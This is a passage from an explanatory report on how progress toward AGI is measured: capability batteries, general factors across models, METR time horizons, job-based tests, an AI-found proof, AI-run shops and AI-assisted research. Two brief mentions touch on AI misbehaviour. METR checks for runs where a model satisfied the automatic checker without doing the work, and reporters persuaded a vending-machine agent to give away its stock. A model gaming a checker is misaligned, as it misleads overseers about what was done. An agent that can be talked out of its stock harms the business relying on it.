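| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A person grades each model with the best tests available at the time, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions. But two graders can reach different totals for the same model, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

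A score of 100 is a higher standard than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. It requires mastery in every domain, which Hendrycks and colleagues say describes a highly proficient person rather than just anyone with a college degree.

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The tasks include summarising the end of a draft novel the user shared the day before and applying a format the user introduced earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call the weakness a form of amnesia and consider it perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI. They use the term "capability contortions" for ways of hiding such weaknesses behind strengths, such as putting everything the model needs to remember into a very long context window. They argue this is expensive and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience.

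Whether learning is stored in notes or weights affects this score, though Brockman called it a detail. A system that saves notes on every conversation could answer many of the memory questions. It might earn most of the ten points if the grader accepted the notes, but it would still get none if the grader counted only what the model itself retains.

The 57% is the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than a year before GPT-6 Astra. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 mainly concern two parts of on-the-spot reasoning, discovering rules and adapting to feedback. GPT-5 lost three points across these two parts, so full marks on both would have raised its total only to 60%. Someone who shares Chollet's view of intelligence would give those abilities far more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, but they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

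Speed is the hardest domain to defend as a measure of intelligence. GPT-5 lost points partly because it often takes a long time to answer when it reasons first. Faster chips could raise its score without adding to its knowledge or understanding.

### How an average hides a missing ability

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 90%, which looks close to AGI. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0%, because a single zero makes the product zero.

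Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total would be misleading in the same case, a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts. That comparison fits their total poorly, because when scores are added, a high score in one area can make up for a zero in another.

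A family of averages called power means lies behind both calculations. Each score is raised to a power *p*, and the average of the results is then raised to the power 1/*p*. With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Smaller values of *p* penalise imbalance more. Applied to the published domain scores, the different averages give these results:

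| Method | Nine full marks and a zero | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90% | 27% | 57% |
| Power mean, *p* = ½ | 81% | 15% | 49% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The geometric mean reflects the missing ability but is a poor measure of progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0%, although GPT-5 did better in seven domains and worse in none. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If a generous grader gave GPT-5 one point out of ten for memory storage, its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 49%, while its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 58%. The middle option avoids both problems, but it requires choosing *p*, and the right value depends on the work. A translator can manage without a sense of rhythm, but forgetting every conversation overnight would be a serious problem in almost any job.

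Deciding whether a system is AGI under this definition doesn't require an average, because a zero in any domain rules it out. Averages matter only for describing how far a system has come.

Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's "jagged" because it combines superhuman strengths with weaknesses that no capable person would have. A model's performance can also vary from one attempt to the next. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 prompts. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presents it as a test of reliability. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it checks whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. This is a much stricter standard than being right on average, because small error rates add up over repeated attempts, as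 they do over an agent's long tasks.

DeepMind also offered $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that the leading models still fail. Toby Walsh predicted that Astra would fail at things an eight-year-old can do, and the contest may produce examples. But it can't show how common such failures are, because it rewards people for finding them.

### A general factor across models

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and the same may be true of language models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the differences between models. They nonetheless concluded that the models showed achievement rather than intelligence, because the factor resembled crystallised intelligence and they found little sign of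 fluid reasoning.

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute looked at how the general factor changed over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models from December 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, because developers stop reporting scores on old tests and the new tests did not exist when the early models came out. Among the eight benchmarks with enough overlap, every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. On the five main tests, for which 19 models had complete scores, the general factor accounted for 90% of the differences in scores.

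He then divided the models into periods and repeated the analysis with four tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the rise and fall to changes in how companies built their models. Until early 2024 they used much the same method, training ever larger networks on ever more text, so their models improved at everything together. Then they began to specialise, with some training models to reason at length before answering and others concentrating on programming or the use of tools.

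The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 64% figure comes from only four models. Krakauer checked his method by randomly shuffling the scores of seven models, which removes any real connection between the tests, and the leading factor still reached 64% or more in about one shuffle in 20. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The fall from 92% to 80% could also have happened because several tests were becoming too easy. When nearly all models score between 90% and 95%, the remaining differences are largely noise, which doesn't correlate from one test to another.

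Krakauer also reports evidence of trade-offs. After he removed the general factor from the five main tests, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models improve at one ability partly by getting worse at another. But removing the factor would create negative correlations anyway. If we subtract a model's average from its five scores, the results must add up to zero, so a model above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five equally weighted tests and no trade-off, the leftover correlations average about −0.25. His general factor weighted the five almost equally, so the arithmetic alone would produce the −0.24.

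Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with advanced science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). These correlations suggest narrower abilities beneath the general factor, somewhat like the broad abilities in people.

### What a factor across models can mean

A general factor in scores across models doesn't imply that any of the models has a general faculty. If a school tested children aged four to fourteen on vocabulary, arithmetic and throwing, the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. That correlation wouldn't show that a single faculty underlies them.

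Models' scores vary with release date, much as people's vary with age. Krakauer found that release date accounted for 47–72% of the differences in scores on individual tests. When he measured each model against the trend for its date, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Release date therefore explains part of the general factor, but far from all of it.

Size and training effort could explain much of the rest. Companies release expensive models and cheap ones in the same month, and the expensive ones tend to be better at everything. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac, among others, as evidence that many abilities correlate highly with the amount of computation used in training. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and their developers aim for high scores on the same well-known tests. All these causes would produce a general factor even if a model's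 arithmetic had nothing to do with its reading.

A better test would change one ability in a single model and measure whether its other abilities change too. If extra training on chess problems also improved the model's legal reasoning, with no new legal material, the two abilities would have something in common inside that model. This is close to Majumdar's requirement that experience on some tasks should help with others.

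The size of the factor also does not indicate how near the models are to AGI, though Krakauer suggests that a single factor should come to dominate as a field approaches AGI, and that the data show the opposite. The factor describes differences *between* models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, so comparing them would not reveal that this ability was missing. If every model had full marks on every test, there would be no differences to explain and therefore no general factor.

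### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, proposed another battery in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It also has ten parts: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own thinking, such as knowing when one is likely to be wrong. The researchers would measure speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

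In this procedure, evaluators first give a system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that have never been public and that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults the system beats in each faculty. This method would measure what educated adults can do, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a grader's idea of it.

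The DeepMind researchers do not average the ten results, because they think a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Their landmarks include a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties and, at a higher level, one that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten.

Most people would not reach even the lower landmark. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would score above the median in all of them. But they are related, and if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed the usual bell curve, the proportion would rise to one in 11. Around nine people in ten would still fall short in at least one ability, so a system that did the same could be as general as a typical adult.

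*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives no real system a score, and the profiles it shows are hypothetical. Several faculties still lack good tests, and many of the best existing tests are public, so models may have trained on them. Google announced the paper with a $200,000 contest to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

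The researchers would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They admit this awkwardly implies that a model becomes more intelligent when someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. For example, a question about a historical date tests search instead of memory if the system can look up the answer. The researchers suggest at least giving the human participants the same tools.

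### Astra and the older proposals

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, checked the public evidence about Astra against a broader range of tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Many are unlike the tests psychologists use. In the Wozniak coffee test, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The robot student test requires it to earn a university degree, and Nilsson's employment test requires it to do jobs that people are paid to do. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it creates something that its designers can't explain from its design.

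OpenAI reported Astra's results on many newer benchmarks, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 41.4% on AutomationBench and, with tools, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam.

Without human results on the same questions, readers can't tell how much of the jaggedness in these figures comes from Astra's abilities and how much from the difficulty of the tests. A score of 41% on a test that defeats most professionals may be more impressive than 98% on one that specialists find routine. DeepMind's use of percentiles is meant to solve this problem.

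The society had less to report on the older proposals. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, it cites only evidence from earlier GPT models, and it says that some other proposed components of general intelligence had not been tested directly on Astra. Missing results don't count for or against Astra, but a claim of generality needs evidence from many areas.

The society also states that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Walsh told Information Age that there is no single test and probably never will be.

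### Whether a test means the same for a machine

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Psychologists have spent a century establishing this for tests of people, but their results do not automatically carry over to machines.

Remembering a string of digits is a good test for people because they can hold only a few in mind, but a language model has the whole string in its context window. GPT-4's full two points for working memory with text are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a complicated problem.

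Failures can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no marks for working with letters, such as finding the one missing from "do_r", yet full marks for writing. Those results would be puzzling in an adult, but a language model can produce them because it receives text as tokens and never sees the letters separately. DeepMind's researchers treat taking in text directly as a form of perception that people lack, and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it from a page.

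A good result on one test is weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person. Learning calculus takes a person months, and each lesson depends on remembering the last, so a good mark in calculus is evidence that the person can form lasting memories, even if nobody tests for it. GPT-5 scored ten out of ten in mathematics but zero for storing new memories. Psychologists can keep their batteries short because human abilities tend to occur together, but a battery for machines has to test each ability that matters. The high correlations across models don't remove this need, since they cover only the abilities that the benchmarks test.

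Much like Chollet, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) argue in *Defining Intelligence* that the usual ways of training and testing AI are likely to produce achievement or expertise rather than intelligence, which they define as the capacity to achieve novel goals. They propose a discipline of "AI metrics", with standard procedures and checks on whether tests are reliable and valid.

One such check is whether scores predict performance at work. Human intelligence tests do this, whatever *g* turns out to be, and that is part of the case for using them. DeepMind's researchers say that nobody has yet shown the same for machines, and that a company should in any case test a system on the actual work before relying on it. If models that scored higher on a battery also did better at bookkeeping and laboratory work, the battery would be useful for choosing between them, even if its memory section didn't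 measure anything a psychologist would call memory.

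## What working systems do outside tests

The most direct way to find out how well a system works is to give it tasks to do. Researchers have done this with tasks of known length and with jobs that people had already been paid to do. Laboratories and companies have also given AI agents real projects and reported the results, including an order for 3,000 rubber gloves and a famous mathematical proof.

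### How METR measures a time horizon

The evaluation organisation METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the model can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

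METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours would make it a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it estimates the length. Each model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the model satisfied the automatic checker without doing the work.

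Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

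Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that *b* is about 0.8, which gives the last two rows of the table.

| Success rate | GPT-5's horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | Published |
| 80% | 25 minutes | Published |
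| 90% | 9 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | 30 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. The calculated rows are therefore rough, but they show why an office might hesitate to let GPT-5 do even a brief job unsupervised if mistakes were expensive.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would help only with the mixed group.

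### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method in March, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Within a year, the tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March that forecast felt much too conservative to her.

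In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days. METR estimates that these horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If every task took people half as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would halve and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong if the error varied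 with task length, for example because METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people.

The known errors bias the horizons in opposite directions. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in the task lengths might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although it could not rule out a cut of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

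A doubling also does not always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty will rise between tasks that take a day and tasks that take a year, so extending the trend that far is a guess.

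### What the tasks leave out

METR's standard tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, a program can score them, and most involve software. They don't require knowledge of a company's history, so METR is comparing the model with a new hire or a freelancer. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when the scoring covers the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

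Developers can most easily train a model on tasks that a program can score, because the same check can supply the reward. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that improvement had sped up in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the weakness may be temporary. Even so, it means the 27-hour figure can't represent intellectual work in general.

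Companies' records of their own work suggest much shorter horizons. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, without anyone stepping in. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's results for the same models. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Other ratios in the essay imply internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. A curve like METR's, drawn through OpenAI's two success rates, gives a similar horizon of about 16 minutes at 80% success.

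The comparison is a little unfair to the agents. Researchers sometimes delegate a task that nobody could complete, such as getting a mistaken idea to work, whereas people have finished most of METR's tasks. If a fifth of the delegated tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete only 80%. Still, unclear and impossible requests are part of most jobs, and a good employee notices them and reports back.

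### Tests built from jobs

Other researchers build tests from work that people do for pay. GPT-6 Astra scored about 41% on AutomationBench, 73% on OSWorld 2.0, and between the two on Agents' Last Exam. These scores cannot be combined to estimate the share of office work Astra can do, because each test uses different tasks and criteria for success.

Two tests from the autumn of 2025 show how much this matters. OpenAI's *GDPval* used tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing plan. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which, and the best model won or tied nearly half the time. The *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, used whole freelance projects, such as making an animated video or designing a building. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client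 would have accepted. Both results are far out of date as measures of what AI can do, but they came from models of the same generation.

Differences in both the tasks and the standards contribute to a gap like that. *GDPval* tasks came with instructions and reference files, and the result was usually a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The freelance projects were longer, and many required video, sound or three-dimensional models that had to work together. A report with a flaw can still be better than a rival's, but one corrupted file can make a project unusable. Suppose a project has 20 requirements and an agent has an independent 97% chance of meeting each. The agent would score 97% on average if the test gave credit for each requirement, but would have only a 54% chance of passing if all 20 had to be right.

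AI agents' ability also varies by task within a single workplace. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. An average of the two success rates would be a poor guide to which tasks to delegate.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The tasks came from one research organisation, and a model can be very useful without meeting this standard, because an employee can correct its drafts. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems, and a system that needs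 such correction does not meet that definition.

### A proof in 88 hours

The most striking achievements have come from projects whose outcome nobody knew in advance. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize since 2000. The equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and the question was whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed. The proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). If they all ran the whole time, that amounts to about a century of continuous work by one agent.

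The agents ran on OpenAI's internal model, not on GPT-6 Astra, so the proof is evidence about the internal model. Memorised answers are a common problem with exams, but the model could not have memorised this proof because nobody had published a solution.

The central idea may have come from people, however, and the credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. A computer has checked the proof, so the dispute does not affect whether it is correct. But if the central idea came from people, the agents' achievement was to carry out a very long and technical plan, which is weaker evidence of originality.

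Mathematics also gives unusually clear feedback. Once someone has stated a theorem in a formal language, a program can check every step of a proposed proof and reject the proof if there is a gap. This makes large numbers of agents far more useful than elsewhere. If a single attempt at some step has a one in a thousand chance of working, at least one of 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed, and the checker will find it. Ten thousand agents proposing business plans would also produce some good ones, but nobody could identify them in 88 hours.

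Mathematics without such checking is more error-prone. On October 6, OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model, with formal versions of many but not all of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, The Rundown AI reports.

OpenAI also chose which results to announce. A single success on a problem this hard proves that the system can do such work, even if it failed many times. But an outsider would need a list of every problem the company's agents had attempted to know how reliably the system can do it.

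### A shop and a café

Running a small business requires less brilliance than the proof but a wider range of abilities, and the feedback is slow and ambiguous. Andon Labs, an AI start-up in San Francisco, has put AI agents in charge of two small businesses.

*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm that opened in mid-April 2026 with an AI agent, Mona, in charge. Mona ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the operational details itself. People made the coffee and sandwiches and received Mona's orders through the messaging service Slack.

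Mona set up the business well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Few earlier programs could have done even two of these tasks without being built for them, so this is good evidence of breadth.

The daily routine went badly. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 6,000 napkins, four first-aid kits, canned tomatoes that no dish used, and the rubber gloves. By May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of the budget. Andon Labs hoped that startup costs mainly explained this. But Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that most days in November still brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of those days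 Mona's AI costs matched or exceeded revenue.

Andon Market, the company's shop in San Francisco, also opened in April. Its AI manager, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a local news site's description of the shop as having no customers and "losing money fast". Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that in August Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. By then Luna had forgotten the staff policy it had written, and someone had to remind it.

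These losses are hard to interpret because nobody ran the same café with a human manager. Many new cafés lose money, and perhaps nobody could make a profit from ten purchases a day. The mistakes with the bread and the gloves are better evidence than the losses, because an ordinary manager with the same customers would have avoided most of those mistakes.

The AI, Luna, also had human help. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that, according to Andon Labs, Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended the dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pandey adds that the experiment showed how much agents struggle to act without a direct prompt. Each prompt is a small human contribution that rarely appears in headlines.

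Andon Labs also benefits from publicity, so it has little reason to hide mistakes such as an absurd order of gloves. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that the café is meant to reveal the ethical questions that arise when AI employs people and runs a business. Such an experiment needn't be a fair test of whether AI can make money.

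Real customers and reporters also do things a test designer might not anticipate. An earlier project, an AI-powered vending machine for which Andon Labs handled the hardware and software, went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock. A system that does every task well for a cooperative user may still be unfit to run a business, where some people will try to cheat it.

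### AI in AI research

A system can be a step toward AGI if it helps build its successors, even if it could never run a café. Evidence that systems can do this has grown quickly during 2026, mostly from the companies that build them.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to release a system. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

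In November, OpenAI published a second report with the main title *Research acceleration* (2026), which included figures on how well the agents did. According to The Rundown AI's summary, their success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

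OpenAI's staff use the agents heavily. At list prices, the median researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day in October. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent was hypothetically willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. The survey measures how highly people value the agents, not how much the agents speed up the work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

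Random assignment avoids that problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The newer model probably caused the difference. The pilot did not include people working without AI, and its single task had an obvious measure of success. It therefore shows that the newer model is a better tool for one kind of research work, but not how much AI speeds up research as a whole.

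Estimates for the whole process are rougher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company's internal information. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that benchmark scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment had no control group, and more chips or better ideas could also speed up progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

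Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of research and development that AI leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, although the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Even when AI speeds up a large share of a project's tasks, the overall gain can be modest. If programming takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it five times as fast, the whole project takes 60% as long as before, a 1.7-fold speed-up. The other half, which might consist of choosing experiments and waiting for chips, soon becomes the bottleneck. OpenAI likewise warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of activity.

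Choosing what to try may be the hardest part of research to hand over to AI. OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement, and when asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said the programming agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and considered it a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

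If METR's estimate is right, and AI accounts for most of the increase, Anthropic would have been progressing at little more than half its present speed without AI. AI's contribution would then be far larger than a pocket calculator's, which makes this the best-supported of the three senses of "step". The tool is helping to build a better-performing model. Whether that model will also be more general depends on whether the missing abilities, especially lasting learning, which critics mention most often, improve along with the scores.

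### Continual learning

A new employee usually gets better at the job over the first year. The equivalent in AI, called continual learning, is lasting improvement from experience after training. A model with fixed weights cannot do this by itself, so the harness supplies its past experience as text, in the context window and in saved notes.

Notes work well for many purposes. They can hold facts, instructions, past decisions and programs the agent has written for itself. They also have some advantages over human memory, because an agent can copy them exactly, its supervisors can read them, and someone can delete a mistake. Keeping its earlier reasoning was enough to raise Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly full marks.

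Petersson attributed the café's strange orders to Mona's limited context window and said that once an old order had dropped out of it, "she completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". A stock list would have prevented many of these mistakes, and the harness could have supplied one. Luna's failure is harder to fix with more storage. A person who has written a policy usually remembers that it exists. Luna had already put the staff policy into words, but a saved copy doesn't help an agent that doesn't think to look for it.

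Some of what people learn is also hard to write down. After a few months, a café manager can tell from the weather and the day of the week roughly how much bread to order, and can sense when a supplier is about to let them down. An agent could use a spreadsheet to estimate the bread order. To judge suppliers, it might keep a thousand notes, but it would have to find the relevant ones and interpret them again each time. Practice changes a person so that they can respond well without this effort.

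Developers could instead train the model on its own experience at work. The main difficulty is that training a neural network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, a problem known since the 1980s as catastrophic forgetting. A practical obstacle is that each company would need its own copy of the model, which might otherwise reveal one company's secrets to another. Safety tests done before release would also be less informative about a model that had changed since.

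Work in 2026 has narrowed the gap over hours and days. Agents that keep their reasoning, summaries and searchable records can now work on a project far longer than 2025 models could, and OpenAI's "research intern" does tasks that take a person several days. None of this changes the model's weights or shows that an agent gets better at a job by doing it for months. Time horizons don't measure this either, because METR compares models with people who are new to the work. A 27-hour horizon means that a model can replace a newcomer for about three working days on a suitable task, but the newcomer would gain some experience in that time and the model would not.

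Whether an AI system has to learn by changing its model's weights depends on the definition of AGI. Notes might not count under a definition based on the model's own memory, but only the results would matter under one based on work. A fair test would give an agent new tasks in its first and sixth months on a job, using the same model throughout, and repeat the sixth-month tasks without its notes. If it did better in the sixth month only when it had the notes, the system would have learned from experience without any change to the model's weights.

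## Expert surveys, forecasts and public bets

Whether lasting learning needs a new kind of machine is still largely a matter of judgement. Several organisations have asked researchers for their views, and a few people have staked money or their reputations on a date for artificial general intelligence.

### Doubts about scaling

The survey that sceptics quote most often is from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

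Two-thirds of the 475 respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. About 55% (roughly 260 people) chose reasoning, and 31% (roughly 150) chose robots and other AI with a body. The 76% figure may therefore come from a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI.

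Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that, according to the researchers, the field was pursuing AGI "the wrong way". That goes well beyond the survey question, which was about scaling up, meaning using more data, more chips and larger networks without a fundamentally new idea. Someone can expect scaling up to fall short and still expect an AGI to include a language model.

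Other answers suggest that many respondents think along these lines. Among those who answered on reasoning, 76.9% rated combining machine learning with older reasoning methods as very important, and 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit facts and rules, make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. Most of them presumably expect neural networks to supply much of the rest. The report's panel of researchers also wrote in its chapter on robots that the field may have "some (or most?) of the building blocks" for a machine with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks.

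The survey is also old. When AAAI published it in March 2025, the best model's time horizon was about 50 minutes. Developers have since scaled up their models and changed their methods, for example by letting agents keep their reasoning between steps. Even if GPT-6 Astra turned out to be an AGI, the 76% could still have been right, because its success might have depended on the new methods.

### The same question in different words

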